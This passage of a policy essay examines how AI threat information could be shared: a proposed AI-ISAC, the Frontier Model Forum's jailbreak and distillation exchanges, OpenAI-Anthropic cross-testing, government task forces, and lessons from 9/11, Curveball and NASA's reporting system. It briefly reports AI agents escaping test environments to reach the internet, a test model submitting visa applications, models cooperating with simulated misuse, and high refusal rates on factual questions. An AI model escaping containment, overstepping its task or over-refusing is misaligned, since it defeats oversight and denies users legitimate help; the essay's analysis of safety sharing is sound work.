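In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber office. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out in February 2026 that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

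By then the plan had become a draft memo. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that the memo was still circulating among the agencies. He said officials were considering several options and he knew of no timeline. The government did not want to duplicate what companies already had, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the centre has opened.

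Meanwhile the government has started other, partly overlapping projects. In July 2026 it announced a group for AI developers and essential services to share information about software flaws that AI systems find (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The group's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is meant to rank the flaws and coordinate repairs, but at the launch the administration had not specified who would run it or how it would protect sensitive data (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Experts thought the government was promising too much, though they expected some help in deciding what to repair first (Geller, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

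A White House task force on AI followed in the autumn but did not include CISA. Experts warned that CISA's absence could hamper the task force's work with critical infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*). Congress had still not agreed on a long-term renewal of the 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat information (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

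The argument for a dedicated centre is that threats from AI affect every sector, while a few developers hold much of the evidence. A bank hit by a new kind of automated attack sees only its own network, but the developer whose model the attacker used may have a record of the whole conversation. An AI-ISAC could bring such evidence together and pass warnings to hospitals and power companies, which do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Andersen worried that if the government designed the centre badly, the industry would set up a separate one.

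IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues against creating a separate ISAC for AI. Attackers use AI as one tool among many, and nobody has created an ISAC for phishing or malware. An ISAC is supposed to assess all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most, so a centre for one tool would fragment that assessment. IT-ISAC already has forums on AI threats, and sector ISACs exchange intelligence through a national council. The government can already give these ISACs any information it has about AI threats. CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities six months before the White House plan.

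IT-ISAC would lose members and influence to a new body, but its argument against one is strong where AI is helping someone commit a familiar crime. A bank blocks a malicious address the same way whether a person or a model wrote the email linking to it. The argument is much weaker when the evidence is a developer's own test of an unreleased model, because a centre built to share information about attacks on its members has no obvious way to handle a danger that one of them has created.

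People also disagree about whether AI should be its own sector. ISACs have mostly formed around critical infrastructure sectors. The US government recognises 16 of these, and AI is not one of them. The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to add it, with CISA in charge, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026). Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure eventually, but possibly within an existing sector such as information technology, which would favour IT-ISAC. He also predicts that agencies will fight over which of them should lead.

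### When the warning concerns a capability

A malicious address is almost ideal for sharing because it is short, it reveals little about the company that found it, and any member can check it against its own logs in seconds. If the warning is wrong, blocking the address usually does limited damage. Some warning signs about AI are nearly as easy to share. A stolen API key, a payment card used on several suspicious accounts, or the server name that linked the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigations would fit into an ordinary ISAC report.

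A developer might find that its unreleased model can plan most of a dangerous biological experiment. Other developers could not check their own models for this ability by searching a log. They would have to run the same test, which may take days or weeks, and the first developer would have to share the test, which is itself sensitive. If they run it, their results are new evidence. But if the test is faulty, four companies that use it will all make the same mistake, and the hub may treat their matching results as independent confirmation.

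Removing the contributor's name also works less well for AI companies. FS-ISAC has thousands of members, so an unsigned report could have come from almost any of them. The Forum has only six, so each recipient can rule itself out and is left with five candidates, and one detail about the model may identify the contributor. Yet the hub needs such details, because it can conclude little from a result without knowing which model produced it, what tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on.

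It is also unclear how a recipient should respond to a warning. It could delay a release, add safeguards, alert the public health authorities or wait for better evidence. Several of these options are expensive, and competitors who agree to delay a product may face legal trouble. AIS could keep working despite a fair number of false alarms because most did little harm. But if a centre wrongly persuaded several companies to hold back their models, they might not listen to it again.

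Some warnings about models can still be shared as easily as a security bulletin. The useful part of the announcement that prompted Anthropic's search in July was, in effect, an instruction to check whether test environments are really cut off from the internet, which any developer could follow. An ISAC could have sent that instruction in June, anonymously and under an AMBER label, if someone at OpenAI had been ready to submit it.

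## What frontier AI companies already share through the Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to share safety information with other companies and governments, including information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed the following year. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept the promise to share information.

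The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing frontier developers have to their own hub. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in the same month as the first commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

### How well companies kept the promise to share

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024, using yes-or-no questions, four of which were about sharing.

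| Question | Companies that passed |
|---|---|
| Has the company joined a forum or mechanism for sharing? | 16 of 16 |
| Does it share information with other companies? | 9 of 16 |
| Does its forum or mechanism share information on risks? | 7 of 16 |
| Does it share non-public information with governments? | 2 of 16 |

All 16 companies passed the first question because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. The scorers could not tell whether members of the consortium told one another about risks. Most of the seven companies that passed the third question did so because they belonged to the Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic passed the fourth because they had signed agreements that let the Institute test their models directly.

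These scores partly measure how much a company publishes. The companies never promised to disclose what they shared, so some that failed may have been sharing information without saying so. A pass is also weak evidence of sharing, since a company could earn points by joining a group without anyone knowing what it had contributed. Across all eight commitments, the Forum's members averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%, but this may be partly because companies that already took safety seriously were more likely to join.

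The companies' own safety policies are not much more precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of them between 8% and 34% overall, with a median of 18%. It also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. A company with such a policy could treat a warning that a rival's model is equally dangerous as a reason to relax its own safeguards, the opposite of what the contributor would want.

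### The agreement of March 2025

On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed the agreement. The Forum had spent the previous year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what they could share. It had also arranged some early briefings to tell researchers at other firms about jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on misuse.

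The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories of information. The table's last column lists the examples from the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update.

| Category | What members may share | Examples from the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning | Security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods, technical indicators | None |
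| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, model autonomy | None |

Recipients may use the information only to make frontier AI safer and more secure. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses. Members may use it to:

- detect threats
- monitor for misuse
- find weaknesses in their own systems
- improve safeguards
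- design safety tests
- prepare for incidents
- train models more safely
- do safety research
- write internal safety rules

Suppose Google finds a prompt that gets its model to write ransomware. Google could send the prompt to Anthropic, whose staff could try it on Claude, build a filter to catch it and add it to their tests. They could also generate similar prompts and train Claude to refuse them. But they could not use what they learned about Google's model to make Claude a better programmer.

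This limit is meant to protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within competition law. Companies can respect it fairly easily when they share a jailbreak. A capability finding is harder to confine to safety work, because a test that shows how well a rival's model plans a long cyberattack also gives some idea of how well it plans in general. The Forum tries to connect the teams that build defences, which should help. Its published accounts do not explain how anyone would detect a breach or what would happen to the member responsible.

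None of the nine uses mentions warning a government or a victim. That may be reasonable for a group whose members mainly want to improve their own defences, but a hub that pools partial warning signs needs someone who can act outside the membership. In May the Forum was still exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

### What the Forum has reported, and what is missing

The Frontier Model Forum says its members have shared the information the agreement covers, and that this helped them make their models safer and more secure. It mentions improved safety protocols as well as the vulnerabilities and jailbreak collections. Members also used the agreement to work on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate purpose or an attack. For example, a question about how a virus spreads could come from a student or from someone planning to release it. The Forum has developed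 guidance on how models should answer such prompts in biology and cybersecurity, and datasets for testing their answers.

These benefits are believable because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and a recipient can test it within minutes. But the Forum has not published how many exchanges took place or which members contributed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it depends heavily on one or two contributors, as the government's Automated Indicator Sharing did.

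The Forum also has not published how long members waited between finding a problem and telling the others. This delay matters because a jailbreak report can prevent an attack if it is shared on the day of discovery, but adds little to what is already public if the finder has fixed and announced the flaw by then. The Forum has not reported how often members declined to share something, or how often recipients asked for more detail and did not get it. No outside auditor has confirmed its statement that sharing led to improvements.

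The Forum has not published any case in which members combined several weak signals into a stronger one, and for pooling warning signs this is the most important omission. A shared jailbreak is useful by itself, because anyone can see that it works without knowing what another company found. The Forum may have handled cases that required combining signals and kept them secret for good reasons, but it could publish a yearly count of them without naming a member or describing an attack.

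### Pooling evidence of distillation

An exchange that became public in April 2026 comes closer to combining partial evidence. It concerned distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately, for example to make a cheaper version of their own model. In adversarial distillation, the copier buys access to a competitor's model, sends it huge numbers of prompts and trains on the answers, in breach of its terms of service.

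Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. It cited people familiar with the matter, and it is not clear exactly which signals the companies exchanged. A provider would probably look for groups of accounts that share payment details or network addresses and send thousands of similar prompts. It might also notice new accounts taking over when it closes old ones.

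Each of those accounts could look like a busy customer's until the same payment card appeared at all three providers. Even then, the customer might be a university buying access to several models to compare them.

This information was easier to share than most warnings about AI for several reasons. All three companies stood to lose business to the same outsiders. A company that shared information mostly revealed how certain customers behaved and did not have to admit that its own model was dangerous. It could also expect useful information in return, and no member had to delay a product.

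The companies have a security argument too. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June that distillation can copy a model's abilities without copying its safeguards. He warned that hackers linked to foreign states could use the resulting models against the United States, and that anyone could misuse them if their developers released them openly (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The argument also matters under the Forum's rules, which let members use shared information for security but not simply to protect their sales. The danger is plausible, but the companies would benefit commercially from less copying even if the danger turned out to be small.

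So the exchange is good evidence that rivals will cooperate against a common opponent, but weak evidence that a company would warn its rivals about its own model, since that warning would disadvantage the company while mostly benefiting the other members.

The events of 2026 are a better test of the agreement, which had been in force for more than a year when OpenAI's agents reached the internet in late May. The agreement covers "model autonomy", so OpenAI could probably have used it to warn the other members, yet Anthropic's search began only after the public announcement in July. Having a channel was not enough, though OpenAI did not necessarily refuse to share, since its leaders had not understood their own evidence.

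Legal doubts remained even about the distillation exchange. Two months after it became public, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also worked with each other directly, each running its own alignment tests on models the other had already released. These tests look for unwanted tendencies, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models so that the tests could run, and both published their findings in August.

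Some of the findings were unflattering. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers.

This came closer than anything the Forum has described to sharing evidence about a member's own dangerous model. A rival has a reason to look hard for faults, and its tests may catch problems that the developer's tests miss. A hub could therefore give more weight to results from both companies than to one company's tests run twice.

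However, the companies chose models already on the market. Customers could have found some of the same faults, and neither company had to reveal what an unreleased model could do. A warning is most useful before release, when the developer can still hold the model back, but it also reveals the most to a competitor then.

### Companies outside the Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's channel began with its six members. In February 2026 the Forum planned a pilot with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on the expansion. Non-members include xAI (which makes the Grok models), the French developer Mistral, the Canadian developer Cohere and Chinese developers.

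An attacker can exploit these gaps. If a reseller like the one Anthropic caught sends refused requests to a company outside the Forum, members may see the refusals without learning what happened next.

Adding members would fill some gaps but make secrets harder to keep. Each new recipient of a collection of jailbreaks could leak it, and a leak would be an information hazard. The danger lasts longer for models with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. The Forum could start by sharing technical indicators with new members and keeping jailbreaks within a smaller group, though the new members might then contribute less.

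In June, Meserole argued that policymakers should strengthen existing channels because this would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. By September, three of the Forum's six members were planning a new institution.

### The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States create an organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the three companies had been talking before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly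 called for coordination on 12 September.

The model for the new body is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA, and the law requires most brokers to join. The AI companies had also wanted federal oversight. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), that plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. The companies decided to go ahead without federal oversight, and had not explained how they would enforce their rules.

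The proposed body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* describes the plans in more detail, based on The Information's reporting. The body would support outside testing before release, certify auditors and work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. It would also write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself. The Commerce Department's AI standards centre already does some testing, but some in the group doubted that the centre had enough resources.

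The reporting rules could fill some gaps in the Forum's record, for instance by setting deadlines and a common definition of an incident. They could also make companies more guarded. If the same companies belong to both bodies, their lawyers will want to know whether mentioning a near miss at the Forum means they must report it to the new authority as an incident.

Membership is another open question. Meta belongs to the Forum, but the planners expect to leave it and many open-source developers out of the first round of evaluations. 李 adds that the body's standards could still cover their models later if they became capable enough. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez has an interest in the matter because his company competes with those labs, but if a few companies define what counts as a "frontier"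 model, they could set terms that suit themselves. A company that distrusts the rules would also have little reason to send its warnings to the people who wrote those rules.

As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the body has opened. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the launch was hoped for by the end of the year or in early 2027, so the body is not yet late.

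Anthropic has started an arrangement that depends less on a company's willingness to volunteer information. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's and a role that includes reporting incidents. The first of these evaluators had begun work by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They might recognise a near miss that the company's own staff had overlooked, as OpenAI's staff overlooked one in the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion.

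## The case for a government fusion centre

Only a government can compare a company's warning with secret intelligence, compel other parties to hand over what they know, and order someone to act. Supporters of a fusion centre for AI, such as Hersman, think these powers are worth the trouble of getting wary companies to deal with the state.

The Moscow procurement manager's requests to Claude looked ordinary. An intelligence service might already know that one of the manager's intermediaries supplied a missile factory, which would make the requests look very different. An industry centre would not help if none of its members knew about the factory.

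Governments can also do more than companies to act on a suspicion. When Anthropic banned the reseller that served virologists, the operator was back within days. Police with a court order can obtain payment records and the contents of a rented server, and a government can arrest people or impose sanctions. A government can also act against an AI company within a day, as one did against Anthropic in June 2026.

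### What four agencies knew before September 2001

The American model for such a centre comes from counterterrorism. The 9/11 Commission traced what four agencies knew about two of the hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi.

| Agency | What it knew | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications | In late 1999, that men called Khalid and Nawaf might be part of a plot. Its older records pointed to Nawaf's surname | Nobody asked it to identify the men, so it did not look |
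| State Department | That both men had obtained US visas in Jeddah at almost the same time | Nobody asked it to check Hazmi's name |
| CIA | In January 2000, that Mihdhar was in Kuala Lumpur and had a US visa. By March, that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles | It did not put the men on a watchlist or tell the FBI about their visas |
| FBI | In summer 2001, that there were suspicious flight students in Arizona and Minnesota | It did not connect them with the two men, and gave its own late search for the pair too little priority |

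The Commission lists ten missed opportunities between January 2000 and August 2001. In about half of them, one agency failed to share information with another. In most of the others, officials had the information but did not see what it meant, a failure that is harder for a hub to fix. The Commission also doubted that a watchlist alone would have prevented the attacks, since neither man was a pilot and al-Qaeda adapted when some of its operatives could not enter the country.

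The 9/11 Commission was more troubled that nobody had been in charge. The NSA waited for requests, and CIA headquarters left the case to its offices abroad. The head of the CIA's own al-Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to direct what happened. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests for a patient with no attending physician.

The government did much better in the last weeks of 1999, when warnings reached local police and airport managers who had never seen such information before. Television coverage helped a good deal. The evening news reported that Jordan had arrested 16 al-Qaeda members and that a US customs agent had caught a man bringing explosives across the Canadian border, apparently to bomb Los Angeles airport. People were also already nervous about computer failures at the new year. The role of publicity slightly weakens the case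 for a secret hub, as does the fact that Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's public announcement.

### How a fusion centre works

The 9/11 Commission proposed a National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) in *How to Do It?*, its chapter on reorganising the government. President George W. Bush created the centre in August 2004, and Congress wrote it into law that December. It analyses intelligence and helps plan the response, but other agencies carry it out.

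Many of the centre's staff are detailees on loan from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies. Detailees can still search their home agency's files, so the centre can use those files without merging the agencies' databases. In the Commission's example, a suspected terrorist travels to Kuala Lumpur and Bangkok. The centre's NSA specialists would help work out who he was and where he might go next. The centre would then ask the CIA to follow him abroad, Homeland Security to watch the borders and the FBI to prepare for his arrival, and it would check that each had done so. Detailees may hesitate to upset the agency that will decide their next promotion, and the Commission wanted the head of the centre to have the authority to evaluate their work.

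The Commission wanted each agency to keep its own database, which staff at other agencies could search, with every query logged. It criticised the usual rule that an official must show a "need to know", because nobody can tell in advance who will need a given fact. It also pointed out that officials could be punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. Lawyers at AI companies face much the same incentives.

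Under originator control, an agency marks a report it has produced, and recipients must get the agency's permission before they pass the report on or use it in one of their own. The marking resembles the Traffic Light Protocol, but an official who ignores an originator-control marking can lose a security clearance. Agencies that would otherwise share nothing may share on these terms. Asking permission causes delay, and people who don't know a report exists can't ask to see it. An AI company might want the same control so that its warning reached intelligence analysts but not regulators.

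Agencies also write summaries that omit how they learned a fact. In a "tearline" report, the part below a marked line gives the substance for a wider readership. Its readers might learn that a shipment leaves on Thursday, but not that the agency intercepted a phone call about it. *The System Was Blinking Red*, the Commission's chapter on the summer of 2001, describes a daily brief whose readers included the director of the FBI and the White House's counterterrorism coordinator. It usually contained less than the president's own brief, to protect sources and methods.

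The missing details are often the ones a reader needs to judge whether a report is true.

### Curveball

In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer arrived in Germany as an asylum seeker. He told German intelligence officers that he had worked on a project to build biological weapons laboratories on lorries. The Germans shared his account with the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out nearly 100 reports based on it. To protect their informant, code-named Curveball, the Germans refused to let American intelligence officers question him. One American doctor who met him in 2000 came away with doubts.

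In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies jointly concluded, with high confidence, that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. The following February, Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the United Nations that the evidence came from an eyewitness and three other sources.

A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that almost all the intelligence on the mobile plants had come from Curveball, and that he had made it up. Another of Powell's four sources was a fabricator too. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice about him in May 2002, but analysts kept using his information.

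The specialists on Iraqi weapons knew how much of their material came from Curveball, but the senior officials who read the joint assessment did not, because it failed to make clear how heavily it relied on him or that some officers distrusted him. The German restrictions prevented even the specialists from testing his story properly. In the terms of the earlier worked example, these reports amounted to a single weak finding.

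A hub could give every source a permanent code, so readers could see that ten reports came from the same person without learning who it was. This would prevent some circular reporting, though it would not reveal whether the person was lying. It would also fail if the same source reached the hub through two contributors and neither noticed.

### The airliner plot of December 2009

Curveball's reports circulated before the NCTC existed. The centre had been running for five years when, on 25 December 2009, a young Nigerian named Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up a Detroit-bound airliner with explosives in his underwear. The bomb did not go off properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

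His father had gone to the US embassy in Nigeria in November to warn officials that his son had come under the influence of extremists in Yemen. The embassy reported the visit, but someone misspelled the son's name, and the State Department did not notice that he had a valid US visa. The NCTC entered the son in its central database of possible terrorists, but officials did not put him on the no-fly list because the evidence against him fell short of the required standard. Separately, the agencies had part of a name and intelligence that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was working with a Nigerian and wanted to attack the United States.

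The White House review of January 2010 concluded that the government had enough information to have potentially disrupted the plot. Analysts at both the CIA and the NCTC could see the relevant intelligence, and nobody put it together. The review found several reasons:

- Analysts who followed the Yemeni group concentrated on threats to American targets in Yemen.
- Their computer systems did little to match related facts across databases.
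- The CIA and the NCTC both had the job of combining intelligence, as a deliberate precaution, but no one made sure that somebody had followed up each lead.

Of the three cases, this is the strongest evidence that access is not enough. The father's visit was a partial warning sign, too weak by itself to keep his son off a plane. The intelligence from Yemen could have made it much stronger, and the government had created the NCTC to make that kind of connection.

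The case looks simpler in hindsight than it did at the time, when the centre was receiving thousands of reports and names a day. The centre responded to the case by creating a "pursuit group", whose analysts follow up weak leads that other teams might drop. Language models could now do much of the reading and matching, but someone would still have to be responsible for each lead, as OpenAI's handling of the June 2026 alert shows.

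### What the Senate found in the state and local centres

State and local governments in the United States also run dozens of fusion centres, the first of which opened in about 2003. Dansky (2012), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes them as collaborations of police and other public agencies that collect information, including on private citizens, and share it with the federal government and often with companies. The Department of Homeland Security helps fund the centres and sends staff to work there and write up what they learn for the rest of the government.

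In October 2012 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a two-year inquiry into these centres. Its staff examined all 610 reports that the department had drafted from fusion-centre information over 13 months in 2009 and 2010.

| What the investigators looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Drafts that the department cancelled | 188 of 610, or 31% |
| Published unclassified reports with some link to terrorism | 94 of 386, or 24% |
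| Reports that uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to stop an active plot | None |

Reviewers cancelled drafts because they contained nothing useful or might break rules that protect privacy and civil liberties. Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers* mentions one report on a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, and others on citizens who gave talks at mosques. Some of the published reports came out months late or repeated what the FBI had already shared. The department had required the writers to have only about a week of training.

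The department also did not know how much federal money it had spent. Its estimates ranged from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion.

One of the inquiry's examples is particularly relevant to AI. In November 2011 the Illinois centre reported that a hacker in Russia had broken into a water utility's control system and burned out a pump. Federal investigators found no attack. A contractor had logged in while on holiday in Russia, months before the pump failed. The centre had wrongly linked the login to the pump failure and produced a false warning, which newspapers reported within days.

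Homeland Security replied that the inquiry was outdated and inaccurate, focused too much on the reports, and ignored how local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. David Carter, the assistant police chief who oversaw the centre in Austin, Texas, said his centre dealt with all crimes and had been useful in several investigations. Federal officials also credited the centres with helping to uncover a plot to bomb the New York subway in 2009, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012). Dansky writes that the subcommittee's own parent committee denounced the findings and praised the centres' "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". PolitiFact weighed the inquiry against these objections and concluded that the government had increased intelligence sharing, but that there were serious questions about how well that sharing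 worked.

The objections are partly fair. The inquiry mostly measured what the centres sent to Washington, but a police force may value a centre for the warnings it sends back and for help with local cases. Such help could have mattered in the subway investigation without producing a useful report. But a hub for partial warning signs depends on what contributors send in, and the centres' defenders offered no comparable figures on that.

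### What exists for AI

President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose office includes the NCTC. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that on 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules.

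The task force set up three subcommittees at that meeting, according to EconoTimes. One coordinates with the private companies that run critical infrastructure, one covers incident reporting and response, and one deals with law enforcement.

Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but had not yet published rules on what to report or how soon. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

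So far this looks more like a policy committee than a fusion centre. Its chair can draw on secret intelligence, but the government has not announced a permanent staff of analysts or said which agencies would lend them. It has also not explained how the reporting system would protect a company's sources or whether companies could limit who sees their reports.

That last question matters because of who leads the task force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Ferguson as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, which had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-October. If either company warned the task force about its own model, it would be informing a body that the head of the agency investigating it helps to lead. Originator control might reassure the company, but only if the regulator could not obtain the same information another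 way. In November the task force discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it adopted no protection.

CISA has been missing from public discussion of the White House AI task force, despite its years of running information-sharing schemes with companies. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reports that the task force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organisations, AI firms and civil society. CISA does have a role in Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that an executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury to set up with CISA, the NSA and others (Mayer Brown, 2026). Gold Eagle was already receiving reports of software flaws from across industries when it launched, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.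 The officials who receive those reports will need to share information with the officials planning a channel for reports about the models that may find or exploit such flaws.

The June order also offers the government what the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) calls an "early look" at some powerful models, without requiring a licence or approval for release. It provides for a classified assessment of the models' hacking abilities. Classification may let officials use secret knowledge of real attackers, but it also keeps most outsiders from checking the results.

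The government testing institutes, which are not regulators, have more practical experience with the companies' models. They are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and the UK AI Security Institute.

| Channel | What companies provide | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| White House task force | Early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, once the system exists | Not yet published |
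| Gold Eagle | Software flaws | Voluntary |
| June executive order | Early access to some models | Voluntary, with a classified assessment |
| CAISI | Models to test before and after release | Voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models and safeguards to test, often before release | Voluntary agreements |

These arrangements have produced some useful results. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could have combined them with another weakness to take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It had good reason to cooperate because it got free expert help and kept control of the repair. It might have been less willing if CAISI had been able to delay the product.

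Policymakers are considering a proposal to make CAISI's tests compulsory before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that CAISI still could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore be limited by CAISI's staff and tools.

The institutes' agreements mainly concern what models can do. They do not give officials regular information about suspicious customers, such as the procurement manager in Moscow, although secret intelligence would probably add most in these cases. Governments learn about such customers when a company decides to tell them, as Anthropic did with the reseller.

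## The case for confidential reports to a neutral body: the aviation model

On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport through cloud, killing all 92 people aboard. In *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, blamed the crew's decision to descend to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe. Confusion over air traffic terms and a chart that showed the height limits poorly also contributed.

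Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. The pilots reported the ambiguous chart to United's new anonymous reporting programme. United warned its other pilots and told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But according to NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), aviation had no accepted way to spread such a warning quickly, and United's did not reach TWA's crew.

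Supporters of confidential reporting point out that the people who know most about a near miss have often made a mistake themselves. They will keep quiet if they could lose their licence or job by speaking up. A neutral body that cannot punish anyone may therefore hear of hazards that a regulator or an employer would not. It can remove the names and share the lesson with everyone, including the reporter's competitors.

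### Why the FAA handed the reports to NASA

The FAA announced a confidential reporting scheme of its own in May 1975. Pilots had good reason to distrust it, because the FAA also investigated violations and could suspend their licences. Air traffic controllers were in an even more awkward position because the FAA employed them.

That August the FAA agreed to let NASA collect and analyse the reports instead. NASA understood aviation, had the industry's respect, and had no power over anyone's licence. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it and grants the protection from penalties, while NASA sets its policy and runs it.

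By NASA ASRS's own count, the system had processed more than 338,000 reports by 1996 without breaching a reporter's confidentiality. Continuity probably helped, since Bill Reynard, the lawyer who helped create the system's legal framework in 1976, directed it from 1980 until 1996.

### How a report moves through the system

In April 2024, a pilot landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington got an automatic collision warning and flew over a helicopter about 300 feet below. Controllers had not mentioned the helicopter. The pilot reported this to ASRS and suggested better separation between landing aircraft and the helicopters that fly along the Potomac. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reproduces the report.

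The form has a detachable strip for the reporter's name and telephone number. NASA's specialists, many of them experienced pilots and controllers, first look for urgent problems and alert whoever can fix them. An analyst may call the reporter to ask what happened. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing, keeping no copy. But NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the name attached.

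Analysts combine reports of the same event and remove details that would identify the people involved. They then code the result to make it searchable and add it to a public database of reports going back to 1988. The public version of the April 2024 report gives the month, the airport and the approach, but not the pilot's name.

This procedure partly resolves the conflict between questioning a source and protecting their identity, which is also a problem for the other kinds of hub. NASA knows who the reporter is for long enough to ask questions and spot duplicates, and afterwards it has no name to leak. With Curveball, the Germans would not let American intelligence officers question him. But if new evidence turns up a year later, NASA cannot call the reporter again.

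### The terms of the protection

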